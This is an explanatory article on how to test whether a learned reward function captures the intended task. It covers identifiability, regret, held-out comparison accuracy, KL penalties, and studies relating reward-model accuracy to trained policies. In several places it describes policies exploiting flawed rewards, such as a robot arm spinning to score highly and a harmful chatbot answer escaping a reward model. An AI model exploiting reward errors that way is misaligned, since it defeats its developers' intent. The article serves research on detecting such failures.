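# How to test whether a learned reward function captures the task

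## What it means for a learned reward to be wrong

A learned reward function is a model that scores the behaviour of an agent, such as a robot or a language model, so that a training algorithm can push the agent towards higher-scoring behaviour. Engineers fit the reward function to human demonstrations of a task, or to human judgments about which of two attempts went better, because most tasks are hard to write down as a formula. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that rule-based reward signals are available for mathematics and coding but not for most other language model tasks.

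A reward function fitted this way can match nearly all of its data and still lead an agent to do the wrong thing later. Defining when the function is wrong requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

### States, policies, return and regret

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of arriving in each next state s′ after action a in state s. One such step (s, a, s′) is a transition, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to it. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The return of an episode adds up its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

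return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The true reward is whatever reward function we use to judge correctness in a test, and the learning method never has access to it. A policy's regret is the true return that the agent loses by following that policy instead of the best one.

A delivery robot starts at a dock, moves into a hallway, and from there enters room A, B or C, where the episode ends. Its user values a delivery to A at 10, to B at 6 and to C at 0, and the step into the hallway earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 9, 5.4 and 0. The regret is therefore 0 for a policy that goes to A, 3.6 for one that goes to B, and 9 for one that goes to C.

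Text generation can also be described as a decision process in which everything is known except the reward. In Sun and van der Schaar's description, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment. Any such method needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. The simplest is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes larger ones less likely, because an action's probability falls exponentially with the return it loses compared with the best action. A third,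 maximum causal entropy, treats the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

Many later methods are adversarial. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy trained alongside it. They compute the reward from the classifier's output, so transitions that look more like the expert's earn more reward. Training alternates between updating the policy on that reward and updating the classifier on the policy's new behaviour. The policy is called the sampler policy because its behaviour supplies part of the reward's training data.

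### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The method trained a reward model on their choices and, at the same time, trained a policy on the reward model's output. Contractors kept comparing new clips of the policy as it trained. Learning a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

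The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R̂(σ) for the learned reward summed over clip σ. Then

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R̂(σ₁) / [exp R̂(σ₁) + exp R̂(σ₂)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(σ₂) − R̂(σ₁))), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If one clip leads by 1, the model predicts that the judge will pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 4, 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −log P over the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the judge could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better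 clip is obvious, and the formula alone gives such mistakes a probability close to zero.

For language models, the comparison is between two answers to the same prompt rather than two clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore changes no prediction. If an answer to one prompt scores 7 and an answer to another scores 3, the scores give no reason to think the first answer is better.

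### Why data do not settle the reward

Suppose the robot's user demonstrates a thousand deliveries to room A. A reward of 10 for room A and 6 and 0 for the other two rooms explains them, and so does the same reward with the 6 and 0 swapped. *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient, gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which also fits because it makes every policy optimal. More demonstrations of the same kind would not show which of these rewards is right. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

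Some of this freedom is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that two changes leave the best policies alone whatever the dynamics: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and potential shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Two rewards therefore belong to the same equivalence class when

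R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0.

The robot example shows how the added terms cancel. Suppose the dock has potential 2, the hallway 5 and the rooms 0. The step into the hallway now earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 instead of 0, and entering a room earns 5 less than before. The three returns become 7, 3.4 and −2. Each has dropped by exactly 2, the potential of the starting state, so their order and the gaps between them are unchanged. A tester who compared the two reward tables entry by entry would find differences everywhere, but those differences are no cause for concern.

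Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change outside this class can produce a worse policy under some dynamics. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that ends when the robot reaches a room door, it can reward the robot for lingering in the hallway. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) exclude this case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by fixing the potential at zero in terminal states.

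"Harmless" here means that the best policies stay the same, though training can still be affected. A well-shaped reward gives earlier feedback and can make learning much faster. Scale also matters when training subtracts a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as is common with language models, because doubling every score halves the penalty's relative weight.

The data determine how much the learned reward can still vary in ways that aren't harmless. Skalse and colleagues calculated this for a range of data sources, under the generous assumption that the data are unlimited and follow the learner's model exactly.

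| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while its average stays the same |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Only the reward of impossible transitions |
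| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and the reward of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | The same, plus positive scaling and possibly more |

Judges who sometimes make mistakes are more informative than judges who never do, because the rate at which they pick the worse clip shows the size of the gap as well as the order. Suppose the robot's learner knows for certain that A beats B and B beats C, but not by how much. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C fit that order, and so do rewards of 10, 4 and 0. Suppose the robot must then choose between a sure delivery to B and a lift that goes to A or C with equal chance. The lift is worth 5 on average, so B is the better choice under the first set of rewards and the lift is better under the second.

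Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model for language only needs to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency. This is true for picking the best of several finished answers to one prompt, but correct ranking is not enough when a policy has to choose between uncertain outcomes. The spacing of the scores also affects training speed.

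The second row of the table has a worse problem. Suppose one button in the hallway sends the robot to A or B with equal chance. The demonstrations can determine that the average reward for pressing it is 8, but not how that reward splits between A and B, since (10, 6) and (16, 0) both average 8. If an engineer rewires the button so that it always leads to B, the two rewards imply different decisions about whether to press it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the data leave this split undetermined, the learned reward can take any average value for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

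Fu and colleagues describe a related failure. If a learned reward depends only on the state and the action, it can encode the training dynamics and assign a high value to pressing button 1 because that button used to open room A. If the buttons are swapped, pressing button 1 still gets a high reward, because the learned function reflects the expert's habits rather than the expert's goal.

Evidence from more than one setting narrows the range of rewards that fit the data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for maximum-entropy demonstrators, behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose those environments so that few demonstrations suffice. Changing the assumed model of human judgment can also help. *On Generalizing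 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites findings that the reward is easier to identify if people compare clips by regret than by summed reward.

All of these results assume that people behave as the model predicts, but they don't. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while behavioural research finds that people discount hyperbolically (steeply at first, then more slowly) and often care about risk. A learner with the wrong model of its demonstrator can become confident in the wrong reward, and more data only increase that confidence.

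### An error that waits for a locked door

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. The user ranks A above B above C, but the model learns A above C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, which is what the user wants.

The robot's learned reward is 10 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The policy trained on it has zero regret, so an observer would see no fault. Then someone locks room A. The best remaining choice is B, with a true return of 5.4, but the robot, retrained on its learned reward, goes to C and gets a true return of 0. Its regret rises to 5.4, the largest possible with A locked, although the reward function has not changed.

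A single confident judgment between B and C could have exposed the mistake by contradicting the learned order. But the clips come from the sampler policy, and if that policy learns early to go to A, the user may never see a clip of B beside a clip of C.

Whether the learned reward was wrong before the door was locked depends on its use. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. If the application is one policy for one unchanging building, this reward was good enough. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, reply that the engineer could then keep the policy and throw the reward away, and so has only learned a policy. People usually want the reward because they mean to reuse it, either to train a stronger agent or to work somewhere new. A workable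 definition is therefore that a learned reward is wrong for a given use if optimising it under the conditions of that use produces a policy with substantial regret. The conditions belong in the definition, and most disagreements between tests come from testers having different conditions in mind.

### What can serve as the true reward

Regret needs a true reward to measure it by, and outside a laboratory nobody has one. Testers use four substitutes.

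The cleanest standard for judging a learned reward is a hidden environment reward. The researcher takes a simulated task that already has a reward function, hides that function from the learner, and uses it to produce the training data. Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the hidden reward and gave the learner only the expert's demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons from human contractors and also from a synthetic judge that always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. The researcher can then use the hidden reward to compute the true return of any policy exactly.

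Tests with simulated labels are less realistic. McKinney and colleagues drew their labels from the Bradley–Terry model itself, so the learner's assumption about its judge held perfectly, and such a test cannot detect errors that arise when real people depart from that model. The tasks are also simple. The hidden reward in one of their main environments, a running robot called HalfCheetah, is close to a linear formula. A built-in reward is also not always the best guide to its own task. On some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, policies trained on human feedback earned more of the built-in reward than policies trained on that reward directly, perhaps because the human judgments produced a better-shaped reward.

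Language tasks have no built-in reward to hide, so researchers train a large "gold" reward model on plenty of human data and treat its scores as true. Gleave and colleagues proposed the general idea for benchmarks, where the effort of building the reference is needed only once. A gold model's scores are consistent and easy to obtain. But the model is itself a learned reward, with every weakness described so far, and a smaller model trained on similar data may share its mistakes, in which case both pass the test.

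When a program can check the answer to a task, correctness can serve as the true reward. The program applies the same test every time, so flattery and confident formatting do not affect the result. However, it measures only the part of the task that it checks. If it checks only the final number, a correct number after a muddled explanation gets full marks.

Human judgments come closest to what the reward was meant to capture, but people are slow and inconsistent, and they can assess only what they see and understand. For tasks without a reward function, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, Christiano and colleagues could only state the goal in words, have a person judge the behaviour, and publish videos. Using people as the standard also raises the problem Skalse and Abate describe again, because a person's judgment is evidence of what they want, and that evidence can be wrong.

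None of the four is good enough on its own for a reward that matters. A sensible tester would first find faults under a hidden reward, where they can be measured exactly, and then check with people whether the same faults appear in the real task.

### Why watching one trained policy is a weak test

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and researchers have used it since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The results can make a reward look better or worse than it is.

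Judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it can fail a good reward when training goes wrong. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with language models when reward variance is low. Reward variance measures how far apart the reward model's scores are for answers that the current policy is likely to give. A model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, with large gaps only for answers that the policy almost never writes. The training objective is then nearly flat, so the policy improves slowly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. In the extreme case, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily more slowly than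 an almost completely inaccurate one.

Two further results by Razin and colleagues show why it is hard to judge a learned reward from a single training run. The same reward model can give high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so the result depends on which policy the tester trained. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward also sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, and in those cases the rollout method would have ranked the true reward lower.

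Scoring a failed policy and a competent one with the learned reward shows whether the reward or the training is at fault. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained one policy on a learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both policies with both rewards. In a task where a robot arm should reach a target, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. It reached the target in 10% of attempts, against 83% for the other policy. Yet it scored about 45 points on the learned reward, while the other policy scored about 3. If training had failed, the spinning policy would have scored poorly on the reward it was trained to maximise, so the fault lay in the reward. The check needs a competent policy for comparison, which is easy to get in a simulator but may not exist for a new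 task.

False passes are harder to catch because nothing looks wrong. The robot that goes to A is one example. Gleave and colleagues constructed another on a three-by-three grid, with two reward functions called Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, which goes through the middle row. When the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff goes through the top row instead, where it incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids risking a penalty of 4. Anyone who tested only the case where every move succeeds would wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equivalent.

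A policy can also pass because its training was too weak to find the error. Some rewards give high scores to states whose true value is low, and a policy that explores little may never reach them. A more capable agent, or a longer run, might find them quickly. Gleave and colleagues state that any method that treats the reward as a black box has predictive power only for the transitions that come up during testing. The sampler policy's success is especially weak evidence because the reward was shaped by that policy's behaviour. McKinney and colleagues found rewards whose samplers did well while new policies trained on them did badly.

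Researchers have therefore developed five tests that vary what a single trained policy holds fixed. In rising order of cost and effort, each answers a different question:

1. **Held-out comparisons.** Does the learned reward put new pairs of behaviours in the same order as the judges?
2. **Reward distance.** How far is it from the true reward over a chosen set of transitions, once harmless scaling and shaping no longer count? EPIC, the measure Gleave and colleagues introduced, answers this without training a policy.
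3. **Retraining.** Can a relearner, a newly initialised policy trained on the frozen reward alone, learn the task?
4. **A changed environment.** Does a policy trained on the reward still do the task when the layout or the dynamics are different?
5. **Harder optimisation.** As a policy pushes the learned reward higher and higher, does the true reward keep rising, and at what point does it start to fall?

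## Testing a learned reward on held-out comparisons

The easiest way to test a reward model is to set aside some of the engineer's existing comparisons before training it. The trained model then scores both items in each held-out pair, and the engineer counts how often the item the judge preferred gets the higher score. This test needs no policy training, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way of evaluating reward models for language.

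### Running the test

The result is the model's accuracy:

accuracy = (comparisons where the preferred item outscores every rival) / (all comparisons)

Most test sets pair each preferred answer with one rival, so random guessing scores 50%. Some newer reward models produce no score. These generative reward models are language models that read two answers and write which is better, sometimes after reasoning at length. Their verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the order.

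Splitting the data by prompt or episode is safer than splitting it by pair. If answers to one prompt appear on both sides of the split, the model can get held-out pairs right by memorizing training data.

A tester also needs to know how much the measured accuracy varies by chance and how high it could go. With 1,000 comparisons and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will be within 2.5 points of the true one 95% of the time. The highest possible accuracy depends on how consistently the judges answer. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a perfect reward function agrees with them on only 95% of pairs. Members of the public disagree far more. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, and even a panel of strong language models matched only 68.6% of them. An accuracy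 of 67% may therefore be poor on one set of comparisons and close to the limit on another. A tester can find out which by having a second person judge some of the same pairs.

### Choosing the prompts, answers and rivals

Accuracy depends on which comparisons are in the set. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured which choices make accuracy a better guide to the policy that training produces. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the gold reward model, with the other nine as learned rewards, giving 90 pairings.

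For each pairing they optimised a policy in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. They then calculated the share of the possible improvement that was achieved by optimising the learned reward. If optimising the gold model's reward raises the true return from 2 to 6, and optimising the learned reward raises it to 5, the share is 0.75.

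Wen and colleagues took their prompts and answers from *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark toolkit for reward models. On this set, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the reward models in the same order.

The test prompts should resemble those the policy will receive. For best-of-n on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding prompts. PPO did not show this pattern, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others. But as Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, the rank correlation for PPO fell steadily.

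Prompts should also be new. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that none appeared in twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, although the new format is also harder.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, doubts that any general set of comparisons can adequately test a reward model, because what counts as a good answer depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation running it. Ma and colleagues built a set specifically for personalised question answering. In each pair, the preferred answer meets a particular user's criteria and the rejected one is designed to miss them. They report that accuracy on this set predicts both best-of-n and PPO results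 better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does. Some of that advantage is built in because the same criteria also define success for the trained policy, as they should when a test is matched to its use. Oddly, the reward models normally received no information about the user. The best of them still reached 75.9% accuracy in one category, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between personal criteria and general quality.

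The source of the answers also matters. Bad answers are easy to get by asking a weak model or inserting a mistake into a good answer, but Frick and colleagues object that such mistakes look different from the ones a reward model has to score in training. For part of their benchmark, they drew 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model and used a program to mark each one right or wrong.

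Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from drawing the answers from the policy that the engineer plans to train. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the original mixture of sources. The quality of the answers made more difference. Pairs of middling and poor answers were most informative about best-of-n, while pairs of excellent and middling answers were most informative about PPO. PPO pushes the policy further, so more of the reward model's comparisons during the run are between good answers.

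Adding more answers to each comparison makes the test harder. RewardBench 2 mostly uses one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that orders each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the right answer out of four 73% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, going from two answers per prompt to five raised the correlations by a few hundredths. When they held the number of human judgments fixed, the extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO, so a tester with a limited number of judgments loses little by using pairs.

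### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two scores. A reward model is calibrated if judges pick the higher-scoring item as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the gap, which is about 73% of the time for a gap of 1. A tester can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each group with how often judges picked the higher-scoring item, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error.

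The spacing of scores can change a policy's choices, which is a reason to measure calibration, but Wen and colleagues found that calibration error had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06 with their best-of-n and PPO results. Their set-up may explain much of this. Doubling every score ruins a model's calibration but doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. It also doesn't change the best policy for PPO here, because they trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

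RewardBench 2 includes a more targeted check for questions with several right answers. For example, a language model asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly say red or green, but not brown. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Scores of 5 for red, 4.5 for green and 1 for brown meet both conditions, but scores of 9, 5 and 4 meet only the first. A policy trained on the second set of scores would gain more by changing its answer from green to red than from brown to green.

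### One bad score among a thousand answers

A reward model can be nearly perfect on held-out data and still make a disastrous error. Suppose a language model can give 1,000 answers to a prompt, all equally likely, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right but gives the remaining answer, whose true value is 0, a score of 10.

The mean error is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, only 999 include the worthless answer, and the model orders all the others correctly, so its accuracy is at least 99.8%. A random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain two with the worthless answer on average, and about one such sample in seven will contain none. Two wrong pairs in a thousand look like noise. But a policy that fully optimises this reward gives the worthless answer every time, and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

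The damage from the error depends on how hard the policy optimises. A single random answer has an average true value of 0.5. Best-of-n with 31 draws raises this to about 0.94, because the worthless answer is among them only 3% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it is among them 63% of the time, and the average falls to 0.37.

The tester is more likely to notice a flaw in the reward by looking at the size of the mistakes as well as their number. In a typical wrong pair here, the rejected answer scores over 9 points higher than the preferred one, while no other two answers in the set differ by more than 1. Sorting the wrong pairs by margin and reading the worst ones takes little time, but it only helps if the sample contains such a pair.

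### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out how far a low error on test data can protect against high regret. They define the error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward, over the distribution of state–action pairs that the data come from, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

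The first result is positive. Suppose the data distribution gives every state–action pair some probability, however small. Then for any regret L above zero that the engineer is willing to accept, there is an error low enough to guarantee that the best policy for the learned reward has a regret below L. A sufficient condition is

error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × L

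The condition is hard to meet because it depends on the probability of the rarest pair. In the thousand-answer example, which has a single step, the terms for discounting and range cancel out and each answer has a probability of 0.001. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the mean error would have to be under 0.00007, about 140 times lower than it is. Fluri and colleagues prove that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so it isn't much stricter than it needs to be. A full optimiser would do just as badly if the worthless answer scored 1.01 instead of 10, even though the mean error would then be only 0.001.

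In language tasks, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. No test could establish an error that small.

The second result instead fixes the error at some value ε, as a tester does in practice. If a policy has a regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits together make up less than ε of the data, then some reward function has an error of at most ε and a best policy with a regret of at least L. One such function equals the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, which get the highest reward. Those pairs make up so little of the data that changing their rewards hardly affects the average error.

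Collecting different data doesn't always help. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit entirely separate pairs, no distribution of data can cover them all well, so every distribution is unsafe at error ε. In the example, an error of 0.01 sets the threshold at 100 bad policies, and about 500 of the answers have a true value of 0.5 or less. However the tester spreads the test data, at least one of these answers gets less than 1% of it.

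In his LessWrong summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives a chatbot example. Engineers train a reward model to favour refusals of harmful requests, but a harmful answer can be written in endless styles, such as with a cat emoji replacing every space. The training data contain almost none of these answers, so giving one a high score barely affects the model's error. Fluri also shows that the negative results extend to common training objectives, including those based on comparisons.

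These worst-case results show that a reward function with a low error can still have a harmful best policy, so a low error alone does not guarantee safety. They do not show how likely training is to produce such a reward function. Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody knows how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mechanism.

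### What a penalty for moving away changes

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is a weight λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy under the penalised reward has a simple form: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the thousand answers, this gives:

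| Penalty weight λ | Chance of the worthless answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.04 |

A penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from the worthless answer also prevents nearly all improvement. No penalty weight raises the average above 0.52, whereas an error-free reward with a weight of 0.1 would raise it to 0.90. Best-of-n did far better with the same faulty reward because it uses only the order of the scores. The penalised policy responds to their size, so a score of 10 outweighs any penalty weak enough to let the policy learn much from the other answers.

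Fluri and colleagues prove that, in penalised training, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting one. This holds if the starting policy is not already optimal under the penalised true reward and the data give every state–action pair some probability. For a fixed error, large regret remains possible if the data give low enough probability to what some worst policy does, and how low depends on the penalty. They separately prove that large regret is possible for language models trained on comparisons of their own answers if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold in practice because a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

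Shang and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about rare answers because they study the path of training rather than its end point. In a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, they prove that two rewards differing only on sufficiently improbable answers lead to nearly the same policy. In the simplest case, the upward push on an answer equals its current probability times the gap between its score and the average score, so a very rare answer gets very little push even if its score is huge.

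The two results are compatible, because Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the maximum probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length grows. The guarantee would also offer little reassurance in the thousand-answer example, where the worthless answer starts out as likely as any other and the push toward it is about 19 times the push toward the best answer. If its starting probability were one in a billion, the push would be a million times weaker, and a short run would probably never find it.

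### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Theory does not determine how well a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts the performance of policies trained on it. Several groups have measured this by training policies on many reward models and comparing the results with accuracy.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Standard for the result | Correlation with accuracy |
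|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimization | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard benchmarks | Low; results level off |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Gold reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

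Frick and colleagues ran the only one of these studies in which people judged the trained models. Each of nine reward models scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used these scores to make pairs of better and worse answers, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the better answer in each pair. The nine copies were on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, for six days in September 2024. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error. The copy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, came last.

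Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these rankings. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak area. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95, and the researchers had tried many metrics to find the best one.

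Frick and colleagues also found that accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human rankings, whereas Wen and colleagues found a clearly positive correlation on the same benchmark. The choice of reward models probably explains the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' ten models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, and accuracy tracked that difference. Frick and colleagues chose popular models that already scored well on RewardBench, so the models differed little in the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Some of the remaining differences in score may have come from developers tuning their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues see a hint of this, since scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less closely for models trained by others than for their own models.

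How well held-out accuracy predicts results also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-n selects from answers that the starting policy already gives, which a held-out set can cover reasonably well. PPO moves the policy towards answers that may be nothing like the test set. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy was an excellent guide to best-of-16 results. With PPO, low-scoring reward models did worse, but models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, raising the average result on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60.

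Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help at all in PPO training. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise engineers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model. On this evidence, accuracy is useful for ruling out poor reward models but much less useful for ranking good ones.

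Wen and colleagues also calculated what a given accuracy would imply if random noise were the learned reward's only fault. If the true scores follow a normal distribution and the learned reward adds independent normal noise, an accuracy of 75% implies that half of any gain in the learned reward is real, and an accuracy of 90% implies that about nine tenths is. Actual reward models departed from this pattern. At similar accuracies, some kept improving the true reward under heavier optimisation while others began to reduce it. The thousand-answer reward is an extreme case, since under the noise model its 99.8% accuracy would imply that practically all of the gain is real.

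Shang and colleagues measured their weaker correlations by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They suspected that plain accuracy counts too many harmless mistakes. If a bad answer scores below the policy's current average, training will usually make it less likely, so it hardly matters whether it outscores some other answer. Leaving these mistakes out of the count usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Even this corrected accuracy omits other factors, including reward variance, which Razin and colleagues showed can determine the speed of training.

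### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Generative reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they train a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

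The judges' written reasons suggested an explanation. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write lists. Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasons did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The gaps were similar on the other two benchmarks.

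Checking reasons adds little work to the test because it still needs no policy training. But Gemini 3 Pro also produced the reference explanations, so the check partly measures agreement with Gemini. A judge's written reasons also may not be what drove its verdict. A second experiment gives stronger support for checking reasons. Lai and colleagues trained judges to get both the verdict and the reasons right. These judges were about as accurate as ones trained on verdicts alone, or slightly more so, and produced better policies.

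Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. They trained some judges of short stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges were better in seven of eight settings, according to a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

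Selecting by accuracy would also have picked the worse of two versions of the same judge. A reasoning judge had an accuracy of 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

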